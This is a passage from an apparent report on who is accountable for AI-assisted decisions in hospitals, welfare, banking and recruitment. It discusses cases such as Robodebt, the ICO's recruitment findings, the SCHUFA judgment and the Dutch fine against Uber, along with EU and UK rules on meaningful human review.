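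The vendor also supplied editing figures for 960 of the notes, and doctors had left 14.9 per cent of these unchanged. Many of the unchanged notes may have needed no editing, since 68 per cent of the rated drafts had no reported faults. Some doctors changed about 2 per cent of the words on average, and one changed 69 per cent. A doctor who rewrites every sentence to suit their own style can still overlook a missing symptom, so the number of edits is weak evidence about the quality of the review.

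A doctor can check an AI scribe's note against their memory of the conversation, but when a patient speaks through an interpreter, the doctor may have heard only part of what was said. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. The first scribe carried 11 of the errors into the note and the second carried 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, the first carried over eight and the second all ten. In one consultation, the patient said "I do not hear that well" and the interpreter left it out. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language cannot restore those words from memory, so requiring the doctor to check the note before signing is not enough. The hospital would need someone who knows both languages to compare the note with the recording.

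### Summaries of long files

Officials and lawyers use AI to summarise files they don't have time to read. Even a reviewer fluent in both languages may see only the summary, because reading the whole file would take the time the summary was meant to save.

Suppose a benefit claimant's file has 40 documents and the summary omits one, a letter from an employer that explains a gap in earnings. A reviewer who picks four documents at random and checks them against the summary has a 10 per cent chance of picking the letter. If 50 files each have one such omission, the reviewer will find about five. That is enough to show the agency that its summaries leave things out, but the reviewer will miss the omissions affecting the other 45 or so claimants.

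In individual cases, it is better to have the summary checked by someone who already knows the file. The claimant will probably notice the missing letter faster than any official. To use this check, the agency has to show claimants the summary before it decides, which is a way to catch errors and also a choice about how to treat people.

### The EU exemption for reviewed text

The European Union's AI Act also ties responsibility to review in its disclosure rules. Article 50 requires organisations to disclose AI involvement when they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text, or it has been under editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, these duties start on 2 August 2026.

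In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) treats a text as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers can access it. An AI summary of a public-health report on a ministry's website would qualify, but a note in one patient's file would not. The exemption covers only text, so a realistic fake video generally needs a disclosure even if an editor has checked every frame.

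*Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that the guidelines require a person to review the substance and check facts, and that superficial or automated checks don't count. The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. The public must be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility.

The lawyer Joerg Heidrich expects the labelling duty to have little practical effect because it seems to exempt anything a person has reviewed or edited, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. The guidelines partly address this objection by making the exemption harder to qualify for. But readers who see no label cannot tell whether an editor checked the facts or the publisher left the label off, so enforcing the stricter exemption depends on regulators asking publishers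 for their records.

The US rule requires review and specifies the skill reviewers need, but patients don't have to be told who did the review. The EU rule lets publishers choose between a label and a review. Those who choose review must tell the public who is responsible, but the reviewer doesn't need any particular qualification. An editor who can't read the source language could check the facts in a translated article and still miss what the translation left out.

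### When nobody reviews the decision

Before an automator starts work, people have to decide what evidence is enough, which errors are tolerable and which cases should go to a person. Afterwards, someone with the power to reverse the decision has to hear appeals. EU law puts extra duties on high-risk systems of this kind.

Appeals can miss most wrong decisions even when most appeals succeed. Suppose a health insurer's software handles 20,000 requests for treatment and wrongly refuses 1,000 of them. If 100 of those patients appeal and 80 win, the other 920 wrong refusals stand. A manager who counts only reversals will conclude that the software wrongly refused 0.4 per cent of requests, when it wrongly refused 5 per cent. Appeals can also take too long, since a patient who needs rehabilitation next week gains little from winning in two months. So the more urgent the case, or the harder the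 effects of a refusal are to reverse, the more of the checking the insurer has to do before it issues the decision.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when judgement fails at both the start and the end of an automated process. The government used it to recover welfare payments it thought people had received in error. The scheme used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning, but it was still an automator because it raised debts without an official first establishing what a person had earned.

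Robodebt used a method called income averaging. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose a student earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. A year has 26 fortnights, so the average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The student truthfully reported no income for the last 13 fortnights, but the calculation implies 13,000 dollars of undeclared earnings. A few payslips would clear this up, but under Robodebt the recipient was largely responsible for finding them, sometimes years later.

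The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people. The scheme saved only 406 million of the promised 4.7 billion dollars, according to InQueensland (2023). In 2020 the government agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement with the victims.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In the report's preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). Anyone could have discovered this beforehand by running the calculation on people whose payslips the department already had.

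The Commission found faults more serious than a failure to test. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. The minister, Scott Morrison, was told early in 2015 that the proposal would need new legislation. That warning was missing from the version that went to cabinet, and the Commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why. He rejected the finding. Kathryn Campbell headed the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. The Commission concluded that she knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent, and that she took no substantive action when she later saw information that exposed the illegality.

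People could challenge their debts, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, ruled several times that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal the rulings, and it kept using averaging on everyone else. Appeals correct a faulty rule only if somebody has the duty to change it when one case exposes a fault that affects others.

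By the end of 2016 the scheme was also drawing heavy public criticism. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the government still continued until November 2019, when it announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year.

According to the broadcaster SBS, a later investigation into public servants found that Campbell had breached their code of conduct 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times. It also found breaches by ten others but did not name them, so someone whose debt notice resulted from a decision by one of those ten still does not know whom to hold responsible.

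### Loan refusals that staff cannot explain

Robodebt removed the official from the decision, but banks sometimes keep an employee to deal with customers while software makes the decision. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they use, including five bankers and loan officers whose software approves or refuses loans. One described sitting opposite a customer who wanted to know why they had been refused, though the banker had not made the decision. Another had seen two friends in very similar situations apply and only one get approved. He could only tell the other that he didn't know why.

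Two branch managers mentioned customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the refusals did not account for this context, but the software gave them few ways to add it or change the result. Lee and colleagues call an employee in this position an "explainer-of-record", someone who has to answer to the customer without knowing the reasons for the decision or having the authority to correct it.

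Five interviews can't show how common this is, and the study didn't examine whether the refusals were wrong. A bank could reply that it removed the employees' discretion on purpose, because loan officers can be inconsistent or prejudiced. That is a good reason to stop officers from approving whomever they like, but it doesn't explain why they can't see which factors led to the refusal or report a natural disaster to someone who can reopen the case.

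Employees can lose authority in practice even when they formally keep it. Lee and colleagues also interviewed a recruiting director whose team treats the AI's recommendation as the starting point. Anyone who disagrees with it has to explain why to the team, but anyone who agrees does not. Lee and colleagues suggest that, before introducing such a system, organisations ask where in the chain of decisions the AI will sit, who will have to answer for its outputs, and what those people will need to do so.

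### One agent in four roles

These are the duties for each of the four roles:

| Role | Output | What people can check it against | Typical error | Technical duty | Social duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | What might happen, or how people might respond, under stated assumptions | Past events, or real people's answers | People treat the result as a forecast | State the conditions in which results have matched reality | Choose the scenarios and decide when to ask real people |
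| Predictor | An estimate for a real case | Outcomes over many cases | Probabilities are too high or too low, sometimes where nobody sees the outcome | Check calibration and report missing outcomes | Weigh false alarms against misses |
| Translator | Existing content in another form | The original | An omission or a plausible change of meaning | Report error rates by language and type of document | Decide which texts need a qualified reviewer and who answers for them |
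| Automator | A decision already in effect | The facts of the case and the law | The rule doesn't fit the case | Test the rule, record each decision and make reversal possible | Set the rule and run appeals that can change it |

An AI agent can move through all four in a few minutes. Suppose a hospital uses one to arrange a check-up for a child whose mother speaks Somali. The agent first drafts a note of the interpreted consultation and leaves out the mother's remark that the family has no car. From the note, it estimates a 10 per cent chance that they will miss an appointment. It would have estimated 40 per cent if the note had included the remark.

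The agent then simulates next month's schedule and finds that waiting times fall most if families with a low risk of missing appointments go to a clinic across town. It books the child there and messages the mother. The coordinator who must approve the booking sees a free slot, a low risk and a shorter waiting list. The information on the screen is consistent because each step relied on the same incomplete note. Requiring approval for each command would not restore the missing remark either.

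If the hospital makes the coordinator responsible for "the agent's output", it has given one person four jobs and the means to do perhaps one of them. Instead, it can assign each step to someone who can check it:

- Someone who knows both languages compares the note with the recording before the agent uses it to estimate anything.
- The data team checks the calibration of the estimates, and does so separately for families who need an interpreter.
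- The clinic manager answers for the assumptions in the simulation, and for the decision to send some families across town so that others wait less.
- The appointments office owns the booking rule.

European transparency law already splits the duties for a single AI product between its vendor and the firm that uses it. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose website has an AI adviser that speaks to customers through a realistic avatar, reads stress in their faces and voices, and publishes market commentary that no person has properly edited. This system could trigger four separate transparency duties, and the vendor and the firm may each be responsible for some of them. For deepfakes, the European Commission's guidelines explicitly bar the firm from relying on the developer's machine-readable mark, because people can't see it. The firm has to add its own label.

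Someone also has to check the hospital's message to the mother, since it is another translation. The message should include a phone number where someone speaks Somali and can move the appointment. If several families call to say they can't get across town, the appointments office has to change the booking rule as well as their bookings.

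## Assigning technical and social duties before the system is used

By the time a radiologist opens a scan that the software has flagged, other people have bought the software, chosen the scans it was trained on, and decided how many scans one radiologist reads in a shift. These decisions settle much of what happens next. If nobody recorded who made them, only the radiologist's name appears on the result.

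In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, an Alan Turing Institute guide for public bodies, Leslie (2019) distinguishes two kinds of accountability. Anticipatory accountability covers what a team decides before the system affects anyone, and remedial accountability covers explaining and correcting results afterwards. Leslie gives priority to the anticipatory kind because it can prevent harm, and calls for a "continuous chain of human responsibility" from the first design steps to the outcome. To build such a chain, an organisation can list every human decision behind the system, name one person or office responsible for each, and check that those named have the authority and information to do the job.

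### The decisions behind an AI output

Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes algorithmic decision support as a series of "largely unspecified human decisions". People choose which decisions to support, how to produce the output and what to do with it. To produce the output, analysts decide whether to use three months of data or ten years, whether to leave out rural areas or holidays, and which unusual cases to drop as outliers. They don't necessarily check how each choice affects the result, and they often leave the choices unstated.

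Such choices can change the conclusion. Meyer cites an experiment in which 29 teams received the same data and were asked whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and about two-thirds of them found a significant effect in the expected direction. In another experiment, 70 teams analysed the same set of brain scans, each with a different workflow, and their results varied widely. These teams were answering research questions, but developers who build decision software, such as a fraud predictor, make similar choices. Usually only one team builds the software, so nobody learns what a second team would have produced.

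These are the main choices behind a haemorrhage detector, with one possible owner for each:

| Choice | What someone has to decide | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use it | Is the detector worth its cost, and for which patients? | Hospital management |
| What it predicts | Does an old bleed that needs no treatment count as a haemorrhage? | Developer's clinical lead |
| Data | Which hospitals, scanners and patients do the training scans come from? | Developer's data lead |
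| Threshold | How many extra false alarms is one more detected bleed worth? | Senior radiologist |
| Interface | Does the radiologist see the flag before or after reading the scan? | Senior radiologist |
| Staffing | How many scans does one radiologist read, and who helps when the software fails? | Hospital management |
| Appeals | Who looks again when a patient or doctor disputes a report? | Clinical safety officer |

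Meyer borrows four rules from research on automation for deciding whether to use a system at all. The law may reserve a task for people or forbid its automation. Where the law leaves the matter open, an organisation can give the task to whoever does it best, compare the costs, or consider what the people involved need and will accept. The rules can conflict, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

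Inadequate staffing can undermine the other decisions made before the system is used. Suppose a bank receives 6,000 loan applications a day and promises that a person will spend five minutes on each. That takes 500 hours, or a full working day for more than 60 people. A manager who approves the software "with human review" but pays for only six reviewers has in effect chosen oversight in name only, even if every later document describes the review as meaningful.

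Whoever approves the system also needs more than the developer's accuracy figures. Meyer points out that these measure how well the output matches a known truth, while the organisation needs to know how much, if at all, the system improves its decisions. Such evidence is scarce. One review that Meyer cites found 1,836 papers on computerised decision support in hospitals, only nine of which dealt with the cost of putting it in place.

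### One name for each decision

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey of American hospitals. Among those that used predictive AI, 74 per cent said more than one entity was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Hospitals most often named a special committee or task force (66 per cent) and department heads (60 per cent).

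In the same survey, 74 per cent of hospitals said they checked at least some of their models for bias, but only 57 per cent checked most or all of them. Another 21 per cent answered "don't know", even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer.

Several bodies can oversee an AI system together when each has a different task. Chang and colleagues compare this to finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence around a model. If four bodies are all accountable for "evaluating the AI", each can assume that another has checked for bias. Gaube and colleagues found this risk with only two overseers when they documented the duties around an AI system that scores job interviews. One office has to be accountable for each decision, although a committee can advise on it.

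Organisations often assign these duties with a RACI matrix, which shows who is responsible for each task (does the work), accountable for it (answers for it), consulted and informed. *HADA* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI decisions with an organisation's aims, includes a matrix for loans. The software issues each decision, the business manager is accountable for it, and the customer is consulted. Data scientists hold technical responsibility for the system but have no part in individual decisions. The matrix makes clear which manager has to answer if a customer disputes a refusal, but it doesn't give that manager the reasons for the refusal or a way to reverse it.

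A matrix can also be incomplete. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, lists nine things that need an owner:

- model design
- data stewardship
- validation
- approval for deployment
- day-to-day operation
- independent audit
- incident response
- redress for users
- notification of regulators

An organisation that concentrates on getting a system running could easily forget the last few.

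Even a complete matrix goes out of date. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, asks organisations to make sure no duty is left unassigned during updates, handovers and reorganisations, and to provide a way to escalate disputed assignments. Suppose the hospital's safety officer leaves in March and the developer updates the detector in April. If the matrix lists only the officer's personal email address, a warning about the update will go to someone who no longer works there. The matrix should name the role as well as the person who currently holds it.

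### Authority and information

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue in *Taming artificial intelligence* that control enables people to prevent bad outcomes, while accountability motivates them to do so. A person in control can see what is happening, predict what will follow and influence it. An accountable person has to explain their conduct to someone who can question and judge it, and may face consequences.

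People who are accountable but lack control want to prevent harm but can't, while those who have control without being accountable may put their own interests first. Grote and colleagues add that one mismatch can cause the other, when the person in control passes accountability to someone without control. They mention the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots could not override flawed software. Their theory doesn't measure how much harm a better match between control and accountability would prevent, but it suggests checking what each person named in the matrix can see, what they can change, and to whom they answer.

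Formal permission to override may not be enough for a reviewer. Meyer describes a no-win position that arises when a system rarely fails. The reviewer causes a failure if they override a correct output, and has failed to catch one if they accept a wrong output. Management can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance how it will treat a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong. If it waits until after harm has occurred, it will be judging the reviewer when it also has its own decisions to defend.

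Another reason to spread the duties is that the reviewer often has only a small causal share in the outcome. The ResQu model predicts that this share falls quickly once the software classifies cases better than the person does, and organisations usually deploy software that performs at least as well as their staff. The people who chose the data, threshold and staffing may have a larger share.

### AI as assistant, arbiter and manager

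Lee and colleagues interviewed the loan staff as part of a wider study, which shows how differently organisations combine authority and accountability. The other 11 participants were six doctors and five people whose work involved AI for scheduling, hiring or allocating resources. Each interview took place at the participant's workplace and lasted about an hour and a half. Participants also demonstrated the system they used.

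Lee and colleagues found three roles that AI can have. As an assistant, it makes suggestions, and the worker makes the decision and is responsible for it, which is how the doctors used it. As an arbiter, it makes the decision and a worker has to explain it, as with the loan software. As a manager, it directs the work or makes recommendations that people must justify not following. For example, a crew member at a chain said someone visited weekly to check whether staff were following the scheduling system.

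These positions are separate from the four roles of simulator, predictor, translator and automator, which describe what the AI produces. For example, the same credit predictor could be an assistant in one bank and an arbiter in another.

Workers in different jobs needed different information. A radiologist wanted the software to warn when the thickness or angle of the image slices might make it less reliable. A banker wanted to know what a refused customer could change to get approval. A crew member wanted to know why the same colleague always worked at the bar, which no explanation of a single shift could answer. A developer could give all three a confidence score as an explanation, but it would not help any of them with their duties.

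Lee and colleagues call the bankers' situation "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers stay accountable for outcomes after authority has moved to the AI. The researchers didn't interview the system designers or the customers. The workers interviewed for each software position also came almost entirely from one line of work, so the interviews can't show whether the bankers' needs came from the software's position or from banking. Either way, a bank has to give the loan officer the reasons for each decision or assign the duty to explain it to someone who has them.

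### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, because some errors are visible in a single case and others only across hundreds. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining the AI, redesigning the interface or changing how people work. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

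Suppose a change of scanner settings doubles the share of bleeds the detector misses, from 5 to 10 per cent. A radiologist who sees five bleeds a week will find a miss about every two weeks instead of every four, and could easily mistake the change for chance. A hospital group with 200 bleeds a month will see misses rise from about 10 to about 20. But the systemic layer can't help the patient whose scan is being read now, and it depends on work in the real-time layer, because the group can count misses only if its radiologists record each one.

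One person can work in more than one layer, and an overseer does not have to be an employee. Gaube and colleagues also apply their framework to automated insulin pumps, where the real-time overseer is usually the patient or a parent, who can switch the automation off. Clinicians look for patterns at routine reviews every three months, and the manufacturer can update the software.

In Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, the reporting radiologist handles individual cases, while senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers watch for patterns. Compliance officers and regulators check whether the system is being used as the regulator approved, and can restrict it or withdraw its certification. The table below adds the treating doctor's duties to that example, along with a distinction between technical and social duties.

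| Who | Technical duty | Social duty | Authority | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the detector on varied scanners and patients, state its limits and fix faults | Disclose which errors and patients the design gives priority | Change or withdraw the software | Error reports from hospitals |
| Hospital management | Fund local tests, monitoring and a backup | Decide where to use the detector, set staffing and answer to patients | Buy, limit or end its use | Local error rates, workload and complaints |
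| Clinical safety officer | Track alerts, misses and software updates | Check whether some patients suffer more errors, and handle disputes | Suspend the detector during an investigation | Logs of outputs and overrides, and incident reports |
| Senior radiologist | Audit a sample of scans, including those reported as clear | Weigh misses against false alarms | Change the threshold and reading order | Audit results and error rates at each threshold |
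| Reporting radiologist | Read the scan, and correct and record AI errors | Communicate urgent or uncertain findings | Override any output and ask for a second opinion | Images, patient history and the detector's known limits |
| Treating doctor | Report cases where the patient's condition doesn't fit the scan report | Explain the finding and agree on treatment with the patient | Request another reading or scan | The final report, including any remaining doubt |

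The duties also have to connect, so that what one person finds leads the others to act. Suppose a patient whose scan was reported as clear gets worse, and the treating doctor orders a second scan that shows a thin bleed. The doctor tells the safety officer, who searches the logs and finds 11 similar misses, all from one scanner. The officer suspends the detector on that scanner, management pays for extra radiologists in the meantime, and the developer looks for the fault. If the doctor had only treated the patient, the other five people would have carried on as before. If the officer had needed management's permission to suspend the detector, the decision would have rested with the people who bought it.

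### Values inside technical work

The table assumes that people can separate technical duties from social ones. A critic could object that values enter the labels, metrics and training data long before a manager sees the system.

*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) gives the example of delivery routes. Someone who plans a route by hand rarely finds the shortest one, which leaves the driver some slack. An algorithm that minimises distance or time can remove that slack and make the work harder. The client may have wanted this, or the analyst may simply have used a standard objective function, the formula the algorithm minimises. Analysts rarely include where the driver would like to stop for lunch, although it matters to the driver.

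The same can happen with the haemorrhage detector. Suppose a developer tests two versions on 1,000 bleeds, of which 900 are small and 100 are large:

| | Small bleeds found | Large bleeds found | All bleeds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 870 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 94.0% |
| Version B | 810 of 900 | 98 of 100 | 90.8% |

An engineer who has to maximise the share of bleeds found will choose version A over version B, because A finds 60 more small bleeds and only 28 fewer large ones. Most neurosurgeons would probably prefer B. The engineer measured correctly, but choosing a metric that counts every bleed equally was a judgement about patients.

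Choosing labels raises the same difficulty. If a hospital wants to find patients who need follow-up care, its developer might train a model to predict who will return to hospital within a month. The labels would then mark patients who needed care but couldn't get there as not needing it. In the guide, Leslie asks project teams whether their definition of the outcome is "fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable", a question a data scientist can't answer from the data alone.

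However, people with good social aims also need technical facts. Meyer cites research on college admissions which found that including race in an algorithm can make admissions both more equitable and more efficient, even though leaving it out may seem fairer. An official who removed race on principle, without comparing the results of both versions, could harm the applicants that choice was meant to protect.

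### Joint sign-off

One reply to the objection is to have both sides sign off on the decisions where technical and social duties meet, which are the label, the training data, the metric, the threshold and any major update. The engineer sets out the options and how each would affect different groups of people. The person with the social duty chooses one and writes down why. The engineer then has to explain the test if version B turns out to miss ten large bleeds in 100 instead of two, while the senior radiologist has to explain the choice if patients ask why the hospital accepted more missed small bleeds.

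Leslie proposes an impact assessment when the team formulates the problem, another before launch, and more while the system is in use. These would be natural times to sign. Grote and colleagues want developers and users to negotiate throughout the system's life, partly because an AI that learns from its use can change after everyone has agreed to it.

Joint sign-off works well for the two versions of the detector because the whole choice fits in a small table. It also answers much of the objection. The technical/social split fails if it means that engineers handle labels and managers handle complaints, but it still works if it separates two questions about the same label: what happens under each definition, and which result is acceptable.

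Assigning duties in advance works less well for choices that nobody notices. Suppose a development team makes 20 choices with two options each. That gives more than a million combinations, too many to compare. The team can instead change one choice at a time, which takes 20 extra runs, and ask for a joint decision on any choice that changes the result for many people or for one particular group. This would catch a decision to drop rural patients if that decision changed the results by itself, but it could miss two choices that do harm only in combination.

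Bellenguez and colleagues also point out that when analysts and decision-makers divide responsibility, some cases end up in an "undefined area" that each side believes belongs to the other. A list of joint decisions reduces this area but can't remove it, because no list is complete. Organisations can add a default rule that any decision missing from the list belongs to whoever approved the system's use. That gives a senior person a reason to keep the list up to date.

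The reply is weakest when an organisation buys finished software. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 80 per cent of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Such a company may have chosen the labels and metrics years earlier for all its customers. A hospital can still ask for the reasons behind those choices, test the model on its own patients, limit its use or refuse to buy it. But it can't take part in them, and a small hospital may have little power to demand even the documents. The hospital should then sign only for the decision to use the model as it is, and the developer should remain responsible for the design.

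Joint sign-off can also become a formality. A manager who signs 30 pages of metrics at the end of a meeting has done no more than a reviewer who clicks "approve" on every case. To check that the manager has actually made the choice, the safety officer could ask, before accepting the signature, which patients will do worse under the chosen version than under the alternative.

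## When the law counts a human review as real

Data-protection law in the UK and the EU has extra rules for significant decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means. These rules don't apply if a person takes a real part in each decision. A careless review can therefore let an error through and also make the organisation subject to rules it thought it had avoided.

Recruitment shows the difficulty, because one recruiter may read some applications carefully and barely look at others. The *Key findings* on recruitment from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, give the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Applicants who meet the basic requirements complete a personality assessment.

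Suppose a retailer runs a scheme like this in London, Berlin and Los Angeles. In each city, its software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 assessed applicants green, 3,000 amber and 6,000 red. A recruiter reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, then rejects the red ones after looking at each for about two seconds.

### The UK test

When the UK left the EU, it kept its own version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Parliament rewrote the UK rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone, such as the refusal of a visa, or a similarly significant effect, such as the loss of a chance at a job. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making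 in a post-DUAA world* notes that the rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), offers five criteria. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
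- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision

None of the five mentions time, which may be the first thing a recruiter with 10,000 applications runs out of. But a reviewer would struggle to consider the relevant data in two seconds.

The ICO wants reviewers to meet the criteria in every decision. If the retailer checked one red application in ten, the decisions on the other nine would still count as solely automated, although the checks might reveal a fault in the software. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens before anyone applies for a job.

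In the draft's example of a human review that counts, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. In an example that doesn't count, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit, and nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges it. A review at that point is too late to count as involvement in the original decision.

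These criteria are not final. The ICO consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Its *Technology* page lists the final version for publication in winter 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. A court could also read the Act differently.

Ministers can change the test as well. The *Data Protection Act 2018*, which contains the parallel rules for law enforcement, lets them specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Article 22D gives them the same power over the general rules. Parliament must approve these regulations, but they could make a weak review legally sufficient without changing what the reviewer does.

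### Applications that nobody really reads

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

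The retailer's recruiter closely resembles a manager in one of the ICO's case studies. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrated on green candidates and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

In the ICO's example of a review that counts as real, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult CVs, and decides whether each person should progress. The recruiter in the ICO's failing example also uses software that ranks people and makes the final click.

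The same process can count as human review for one applicant and not for another. Recruiters read green applicants' applications carefully but merely sign off on the software's decision for red applicants. Amber applicants may get either treatment, depending on how busy the recruiter is that day. Managers can easily miss this if they judge the process by the people they hire, because someone has read all of those applications.

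Some employers begin with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically remove anyone who answers no. The ICO doesn't treat this as a decision by the system, since the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. The distinction makes sense for a legal requirement like the right to work. But an applicant who ticks the wrong box by mistake is rejected just like one with a red score, and has none of the protections for automated decisions.

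The ICO's findings are good evidence that the problem exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. The ICO did not audit the employers or report how many failed the test. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than others. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

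### What a rejected applicant can demand

If the red rejections are solely automated, the safeguards in Article 22C require the retailer to give those applicants information about the decision, let them respond to it, provide a human review if they ask for one, and let them contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that a general privacy notice isn't enough. Applicants need to know which factors affected their own result to decide whether to challenge it.

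The ICO calls a review on request "human intervention", to distinguish it from human involvement in the original decision. Human intervention should meet almost the same criteria as human involvement, and the reviewer should consider any new evidence the applicant sends. The retailer has one month to act on a request, or three if the case is complex, and may have filled all 100 jobs by then.

Under the law-enforcement rules, police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review replaces the person's chance to object, so its quality matters even more.

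The UK test has an odd result when a review is real but poor. Suppose a trained recruiter reads a red application for three minutes, has full authority to change the result, and wrongly rejects the applicant. The decision isn't solely automated, so Article 22C gives the applicant no right to an explanation or a second review, although someone rejected by the software alone would have both. Other laws still apply, including those on discrimination and access to personal data, but they don't replace these rights.

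An employer can avoid this by offering the safeguards to everyone it rejects. The ICO found that many employers already had standard procedures for contesting recruitment decisions, so they may not need a new system.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. The UK had the same general rule until February 2026 and now keeps a version of it only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

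EU regulators' guidelines, last revised in 2018, also reject token human involvement. The regulators want the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court has gone further by looking at how much the final decision depends on a score.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her in general terms how scoring works but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

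In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know but would have no duty under Article 22. The bank would be in a similar position to the American loan officers who had to explain refusals without knowing the reasons.

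The judgment doesn't define how much reliance is too much. Suppose a loan officer reads every file and still follows the score in 98 per cent of cases. The officer may be deferring to the score, or the score may usually be right. The agreement rate alone can't show which, so a court would need to know what the officer does when other evidence points against the score.

The SCHUFA judgment applies most directly to a business that scores people for others. If a recruitment platform rated applicants for many employers, its rating could count as the decision even if each employer had somebody click "reject". But when a vendor runs software on the retailer's instructions, the retailer is normally responsible for both the score and the rejection. UK courts may consider the judgment but don't have to follow it.

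### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR, partly for automated decisions about drivers. Uber's system had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and deactivated others for low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the board of EU data-protection regulators (EDPB).

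*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked, so there was little doubt that the effects were significant.

Uber disputes part of this account and has appealed. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and denies ever automating a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021.

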